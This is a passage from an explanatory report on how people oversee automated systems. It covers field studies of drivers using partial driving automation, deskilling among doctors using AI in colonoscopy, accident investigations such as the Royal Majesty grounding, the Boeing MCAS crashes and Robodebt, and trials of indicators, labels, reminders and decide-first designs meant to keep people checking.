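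Meta said Instagram tagging was meant to provide a creative tool while giving people control over whether others could use their public content. This is a weak defence of the default, because people can't use a control they don't know about, and the benefit went to whoever was making the picture.

The case for turning a feature on by default is strongest when the feature protects the person using it. Instagram once offered teenagers reminders that they had to switch on themselves, and publicised that more than 90% of those who did so kept them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged in court that the tool had reached only 1 or 2% of accounts and that the company had not disclosed this, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The 90% came from the few teenagers keen enough to find the setting, so it shows little about what the rest would have wanted. Meta later turned safety features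 on by default in its accounts for teenagers.

Instagram offered end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company that carries a message from reading it, but users had to turn it on and few did. Meta gave this low uptake as its main reason for removing the feature. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* objects that low uptake is to be expected when an option is off by default and available only in some regions. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, has encrypted messages by default since 2016. If a company treats low uptake of an optional feature as lack of demand, and high retention of a default-on feature as approval, it will find support for whichever setting it chose.

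Ring has since changed its default encryption to protect its customers. *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* (Bonk, 2026) reported the change in August, and the company began rolling it out that autumn. Under the new system, Ring holds the key to a customer's footage for only 24 hours, according to Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*. The campaign group called the change a big improvement in security but still advised people to turn their Ring cameras off at Halloween. Owners who never open the settings menu will get this protection, just as they got Search Party.

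## Field studies and accident reports on human oversight

Unlike Ring's customers or Gmail's users, drivers of cars that steer themselves and officers on a ship's bridge must supervise the software. Researchers have followed some people with this duty through weeks of ordinary driving or medical work. When oversight has failed badly, official investigators have tried to find out what the people involved knew beforehand.

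### A month with a car that steers

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, while the driver remains responsible for anything the system can't handle. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 with one such system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

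Each driver had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as if it were their own. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts measured how much of the time on motorways and similar roads they used their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as holding a phone, adjusting the console or eating. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project without being asked, so the researchers grouped the drivers by software version.

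| Group and mode | Distracting activity, weeks 1–2 | Distracting activity, weeks 3–4 | Both hands off the wheel, weeks 1–2 | Both hands off the wheel, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
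| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. We would expect this if people gradually learn that they can get away with not watching. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its training had emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits, but group C also had newer software and drove about twice as much. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said he couldn't be sure the software explained the differences.

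The figures for groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist on these roads for about an hour in total, and those in group B for about 36 minutes. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which covers an earlier analysis of group A, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, an odds ratio of about 17 instead compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the last two weeks, with a confidence interval of 3 to 88. That ratio is based on less than four minutes of the behaviour. Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable.

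Drivers also chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, so the wish to do something else may have led them to use it. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich, for example, may wait for a straight, quiet stretch of road and switch the system on first. This can't fully explain the link between automation and distraction, because Reagan and colleagues cite more tightly controlled road tests that found similar differences in attention. The study also can't show how many crashes the distraction causes, because distracted drivers usually get home safely.

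### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault or Autopilot had not been in use. The other 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

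In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 109 of those cases had good enough data to tell how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases and more than ten seconds in 19. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 155 metres in five seconds. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 crashes, and in 82% of those the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied the car's system for checking that they were paying attention.

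The 82% covers only crashes, which leaves out most drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time, so it doesn't measure how often Autopilot users fail to brake. The figures for how long hazards were visible are more useful because they show that many of these crashes were avoidable. But drivers without automation also hit things they had time to see, and NHTSA did not give a matching figure for them.

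Another 111 crashes happened after the driver apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of the override. These drivers knew the car had automatic steering (awareness of presence) but not that it had switched off, so they lacked awareness of operation. NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' systems, which let the driver steer briefly and then resumed automatically.

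NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot was easy to engage and took a lot of control but had weak checks on the driver, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. It also objected to the name, which suggests that the driver isn't in control. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million American cars with Autopilot and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

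The investigation did not establish whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla's published crash rates have the same limitation.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention. On the day NHTSA closed the original case, it had opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reported that in spring 2026 the agency also stepped up an investigation of Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. One concern was whether the system warns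 drivers effectively when camera visibility is poor.

In *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, Lambert (2026) described another fatal crash, in which a Model Y left a motorway in Missouri. Tesla's redacted filing confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but that alone doesn't establish what the driver was doing or whether the system caused the crash.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

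In medicine, researchers can switch the AI off and measure how well doctors perform without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

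Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. Once it was introduced, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The main comparison used only examinations without AI, performed by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648) (confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

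Because the doctors could see whether the AI was on, a real fall would mean they had lost some skill or habit of searching, not that they were relying on help that wasn't there. Bainbridge worried about the same loss in operators. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was helping them.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Eligible examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier with these patients, who may also have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether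 they were hurrying.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower, at 25.3%, than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials suggest that the software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

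The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these adenomas, which matter most for cancer, were rare. Budzyń and colleagues also argued that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because experienced doctors don't change much in a few months. The same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills in that time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone caused the falls.

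In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as "skill reallocation". A doctor whose software reliably points out polyps may spend less effort on scanning and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They thought this was harmful only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

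A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which avoids waiting for laboratory results.

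Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three ended with a lower rate than they started with, and three with a higher one. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final figure was higher partly because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no difference between the first phase and the last. The AI therefore seems to have helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, without teaching them much or making them worse.

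Pedersen and colleagues suggested that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so a loss of skill might be real but fade once doctors practise without help. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A better test would alternate days with and without AI, as the Polish centres did, but include a comparison group of doctors who never used it.

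A Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years also found no decline, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). On examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no clear change. Doctors can improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

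### A cruise ship steering by a dead signal

Drivers and doctors in field studies can be inattentive for weeks without anything going wrong, but inattention by the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty contributed to an accident. On 10 June 1995, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, 17 miles off course, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard. Nobody was hurt.

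In its 1997 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the grounding to the GPS antenna cable, which had come apart about an hour after the ship left port. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without accounting for sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed "DR" in small type beside the position. For the next 34 hours, the autopilot steered by these estimates.

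The officers knew about the automation and had a duty to check it. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took that position from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not have revealed the GPS error. Another receiver on the bridge used radio signals from land and could have given them an independent position, but they treated it as a backup and didn't know that GPS had failed.

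The autopilot's safeguard had a similar flaw. It compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if they differed too much. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed measurements, the two positions always agreed. This case fits well with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

The officers had other evidence. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one and did not realise it was a different buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. Lookouts later reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the planned route. The NTSB blamed the officers' "overreliance" on the automation and the second officer's failure to respond to these cues. It also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training and criticised the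 bridge system's design.

### Pilots who had not heard of MCAS

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 did not even know that their Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The plane crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had added MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. On this aircraft the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over control.

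In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee found that the pilots' manuals and training did not describe MCAS, which made it harder for the crew to respond. The committee listed other causes, including the reliance on a single sensor, a faulty repair to that sensor and poor communication between the pilots.

Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the manual. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to do so in 2016, and that the FAA had agreed. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had since extended MCAS to operate at lower speeds. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived these staff.

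Boeing had assumed that pilots would not need to know about MCAS, because if it malfunctioned they would recognise that something was moving the tail and follow an existing procedure within a few seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings while MCAS was moving the tail.

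Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the night before. They cut power to the motor that MCAS used and flew on to Jakarta. This shows that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing that it existed, as Boeing had expected. But their written report left out much of what had happened, so the next crew and the mechanics did not learn of it. Pilots can describe a fault more accurately when they have a name for the system responsible.

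Knowing about MCAS was not always enough to prevent a crash. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, four months after Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond to the fault. The crew cut power to the motor but could not move the tail by hand at the aircraft's speed. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and inadequate training. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the investigators had said too little about how the crew handled the aircraft.

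### Debts that people could not check

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, affected people who had no duty to oversee it. The government used it to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme averaged that total over the period and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

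Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each and to have claimed too much.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found in July 2023 that the letters did not properly explain the averaging. The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income for the year. The student would have seen that the A$13,000 was right and confirmed it, and the system would then have calculated a false debt. Some people never received the letters and first heard of the debt from a collection agency.

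These people knew that something had affected them but not how it worked, yet the scheme depended on them to catch its errors. Government staff had previously checked about 20,000 possible overpayments a year themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. At Robodebt's peak, the government sent out about that many notices a week, and people had to find their own payslips from up to seven years earlier. The chance of an error and the loss from it were both large, but many people lacked the means to check or no longer had the records.

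Officials had much more information. Holmes found that government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was not lawful without new legislation, and that cabinet approved the scheme without being told this. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers about the errors. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts, but the department didn't appeal. The rulings were not published, so other recipients could not learn from them.

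A federal court found in 2021 that the Australian government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Several people noticed the problem and reported it, so inattention was not the main cause. The problem continued because those who understood the calculation could not stop it or chose not to, and those with the most reason to object could not see the calculation.

### What accident reports leave out

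Investigators of these failures had documents and witnesses that no experimenter could obtain, and could trace a failure back to a manual or a cabinet paper. But they already knew the outcome when they began. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and believe they would have seen it coming. An investigator who knows that the Royal Majesty was off course will see the letters "DR" as an obvious warning, but to the officers they were two small letters beside a position that looked normal.

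Inquiries also mostly examine disasters, so accident reports can show how oversight fails but not how often. The crew who brought the Lion Air aircraft safely to Jakarta appear in an official report only because mechanics didn't find the faulty sensor that night and the aircraft crashed the next day. Nobody counted the ships that lost their GPS signal in 1995 but had an officer who noticed within the hour.

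When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the person supervising the car had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had poor safety procedures and had not guarded against such inattention. Prosecutors charged the supervisor but not Uber.

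Investigators can correct for this tendency. NHTSA treated inattentive Tesla drivers as evidence of a design defect, and Holmes placed most of the responsibility for Robodebt on ministers and senior officials. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame design for an individual's fault. The second officer of the Royal Majesty told his captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't, which would have been unreasonable even with a better GPS display.

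### Accidents that automation prevents

Accident reports don't cover crashes that were prevented, so those show up only in statistics. Reagan and colleagues note that cars with crash-avoidance systems have repeatedly had fewer crashes than similar cars without them. Jessica Cicchino, one of these researchers, found in 2017 that cars with both forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as the same models without them. IIHS found no similar benefit from adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control.

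The difference probably comes from the job each system leaves to the driver. Emergency braking leaves the driver in charge and acts only if the driver fails to. Pilot Assist and Autopilot do the routine work and leave the driver to catch their failures. People also do this badly in laboratories when they have another task. Drivers can ignore emergency braking for years and still benefit from it. Embedded systems that act as a backup like this are good candidates for being on by default.

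AI in colonoscopy has benefits to weigh against any loss of skill. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors who use AI for some examinations may get worse at the ones they do without it, which the trials use as the comparison.

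This rough calculation assumes that the fall of 6 percentage points in the Polish study is real and that AI adds 8.1 points, the average from another set of trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If the doctors in those trials had already lost 6 points, an examination with AI is only 2.1 points better than one before AI arrived, while an examination without AI is 6 points worse. A hospital would then have to use AI in more than about 74% of examinations to do better than before. If the doctors in the trials had lost no skill, the threshold would be about 43%. A hospital that uses AI only occasionally could therefore do worse than one that never uses it, but only if the loss of skill is as large as the Polish study suggests.

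A large American study partly avoids the problem of weakened comparisons because doctors at its comparison sites were not switching between days with AI and days without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes the study, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and compared 42 randomly chosen veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection still rose significantly with AI, whatever the doctor's skill. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 of the doctors, a quarter of whom worried about relying on the AI too much.

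Finding more adenomas is useful only if it prevents cancer. Many of the extra ones are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancer cases or deaths. AI also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths. The most encouraging result so far comes from a conference paper described by HMP Global Learning Network. Between six months and three years after a colonoscopy, 0.11% of patients examined in the AI era developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% of similar patients examined earlier. But other improvements in equipment or training between the two periods could account for some of the difference.

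## Trials of ways to make people notice and check

A light or a label can tell people that a device is there or what it is doing. A light or label would have been little help to the drivers who looked away from the road with Pilot Assist on, because they knew about the system and needed a reason to keep checking it. Researchers have tested ways to help people notice devices and ways to keep people checking them, though some studies measured only whether people said they liked these remedies.

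### Recording lights

In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the small light beside a laptop's camera. The 98 participants thought the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer, so unlike most laboratory subjects, they did not know there was anything to watch for. While they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a video, the camera and its blue light came on for ten seconds. Both came on again later, while participants answered questions on paper in front of the laptop.

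When the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the camera. Given a list of possible events, 45% picked the light. The 45% figure is probably more accurate, because the recordings show 49% of participants looking at the camera. For the paper task, only 5% picked the light from the list.

In a second experiment with 81 people, about half also got a red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking.

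| Task and indicator | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked it from a list | Said the camera had recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer task, light only | 16% | 41% | 38% |
| Computer task, light and symbol | 66% | 93% | 25% |
| Paper task, light only | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Paper task, light and symbol | 41% | 59% | 18% |

The symbol made people far more likely to notice something, and some remembered red arrows or shapes. But the differences in the last column could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the symbol improved awareness of operation. Each person saw it only twice. Someone who has five video calls a day would see it 25 times in a working week, and would probably learn to ignore it or look for a way to turn it off.

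The light on camera glasses is harder to make noticeable, because it is meant for bystanders, who may be across the street. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review, describes a diary study in which 15 wearers said that glare, distance and crowds made the light hard for others to notice. The study did not measure how many bystanders saw it. In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues asked seven students to imagine scenes such as filling in a form at a bank while someone nearby recorded. The students rated purely visual indicators poorly for people who were busy, and preferred designs that added sounds or phone alerts. But they were rating written descriptions, and the researchers had calculated that the study needed 28 participants.

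The 5% from the paper task is therefore the closest thing to a detection rate for a distracted bystander. The rate for glasses could be higher, because people look at faces more than at the top edge of a laptop, or lower, because the laptop was right in front of the participants.

A phone alert to everyone nearby would reach more people, but it would also interrupt them. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China and interviewed 20 about ways to protect bystanders. Bystanders wanted more control over recordings than wearers were willing to give, and the interviewees thought that any notice strong enough to inform people would disrupt conversation. Bukhari and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants preferred a physical shutter to a light. A closed shutter visibly blocks the lens, but an unlit light could mean that the camera is off, the bulb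 has failed or the wearer has covered the light.

### Labels on boxes and on text

A privacy label on a connected device is meant to make buyers aware of the computing embedded in it before they bring it home. In 2023, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested such labels with 180 online participants, using a shopping task that gave people a financial reason to be honest about what a device was worth to them. Participants were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy practices.

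This shows that people act on a label when a researcher points it out, but not how many would look for one in a shop. A label on the box also informs only the buyer, not a lodger, and only once. It goes out of date when a software update adds a feature.

Labels on AI-generated text have had mixed results. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. More than nine in ten of those given a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the argument changed participants' opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's plain label also had no effect on a chatbot's persuasiveness. General warnings about biased autocomplete failed too.

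Persuasion may be the wrong test, however, because a reader who finds an argument sound has no obvious reason to discount it just because a machine wrote it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) did find an effect with news headlines, which readers mostly have to take on trust. In their experiments with nearly 5,000 British and American participants, people considered headlines less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. This happened with true headlines as well as false ones, so the label made people more sceptical without making them better at telling the two apart.

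Notices that people see often are also likely to lose their effect. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps, some of which asked for risky permissions. People heeded warnings about these permissions less and less, though warnings that changed their appearance lost their effect more slowly, as habituation would predict. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, but each irrelevant alert gives doctors another reason to dismiss the next one.

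### Reminders for drivers

When a driver stops paying attention, a car that steers itself usually shows a message, then plays sounds, and finally shuts the system off. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS (2024) studied these warnings in 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently hadn't moved it enough for the car to detect.

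Drivers usually responded to the reminders to touch the wheel within a few seconds, and after the first week they let far fewer warnings escalate. But they had learned when to expect the reminders, and could keep doing other things as long as they touched the wheel when the message appeared. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to get around this way, because the driver has to look at the road.

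Drivers may fail to avoid a hazard even when they are looking at the road. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 people drive on a test track in cars with very reliable automation. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it. So a reminder can restore the behaviour that a sensor measures without giving the driver an accurate idea of what the car will do.

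Frequent reminders are annoying, and some drivers will switch off the automatic steering to avoid them. Doing so would reduce their safety little, if at all, if IIHS is right that lane centring has no measurable safety benefit.

### Planted test cases

Airport security screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. In a laboratory version of this task, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. To counter this, many airports use software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then shows the screener whether they caught it.

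Planted weapons make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a related remedy by giving participants short bursts of images with many targets and full feedback. They found that participants then caught more of the rare targets that followed. People miss rare targets largely because they become reluctant to report them, so a remedy that makes them more willing to do so also produces more false alarms and needless bag searches.

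The same idea can work for people who monitor automation. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses. These people later checked more of the evidence than the others did before accepting the aid's advice, although they still didn't check everything they should have. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, so this result is better than one would expect. The training may have helped because these people experienced failures instead of only hearing about them.

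Participants in the 1993 engine-monitor experiment also stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, but no company would periodically make a product worse to get that benefit. A company can plant errors instead, provided that someone removes them before they can do harm.

Planted cases also measure the chance that a check catches an error (h in the earlier inequality), which is otherwise very hard to find out. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI decisions a week, of which five are wrong. If she approves everything, nobody can tell whether the AI made no errors or she missed them all. If her manager adds 20 wrong decisions a week for four weeks and she catches 48 of those 80, her catch rate is about 60%, give or take 11 percentage points. This estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

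Simulating failures to make people check works only when someone has time set aside for checking. If a thermostat simulated a failure once a month, it would only irritate its owner.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to make people think for themselves is to hold back the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people online to cut a meal's carbohydrates while keeping its flavour by replacing an ingredient. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first, which they could change after seeing it.

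People followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it, though they still followed some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses designs by customer preference would tend to drop the most effective ones. The designs mainly helped people who say they enjoy thinking hard.

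Later trials tested deciding before seeing advice in tasks closer to real work. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, some of whom had to record provisional findings before they saw the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A drawback of this approach, then, is that people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it. The radiologists who recorded their findings first took no longer over the task, so this step doesn't always slow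 the work.

The overall benefit of deciding first therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that deciding first leads people to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, but also 2 more of every 100 right ones. Suppose also that each extra rejection of a wrong suggestion produces a right answer, and each extra rejection of a right one produces a wrong answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the extra rejections add 4 percentage points to accuracy and subtract 1.6, a net gain of 2.4. If it is right 95% of the time, they add 1 point and subtract 1.9, a net loss of 0.9. With a very accurate AI, deciding first makes sense mainly when the AI's errors do much more harm than a person's, or when the aim is to keep people's own skills from fading.

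Making people decide first may also help with only one kind of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at the contrary evidence, from strong bias, in which they have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper cites a flight simulation in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Deciding first would help pilots who hadn't looked at the instruments, but it would do less for those who had looked and trusted the computer more.

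For both groups, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through "reflection machines", which prompt people to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters", which give them grounds to doubt the recommendation. These tools would slow every decision, including the great majority in which the recommendation is correct.

### Showing how the aid reasons

A less intrusive remedy is to show people how an aid reached its advice or how confident it is. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended a direction, and the students got a score after each attempt. They had learned that ships should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel, but sometimes the best move was to turn left.

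In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took this rule into account along with safety and efficiency. They followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but the aid had also changed, since the earlier one ignored the rule. They also contradict themselves on safety. In the discussion of the first experiment, they conclude that ships kept a safer distance than in the earlier study, but in the general discussion they conclude that ships did not.

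The second experiment was a better test because it compared two groups using the same aid. Half of the 56 students also saw a confidence score with each recommendation.

| Difficulty | Recommendations to turn | Aid was right | Confidence shown | Students followed the aid (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

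The score made no reliable difference to how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. It was meant to make students follow the aid less often when the aid was wrong, but in those cases students with the score followed it 61% of the time and those without it 51%. That difference could be due to chance.

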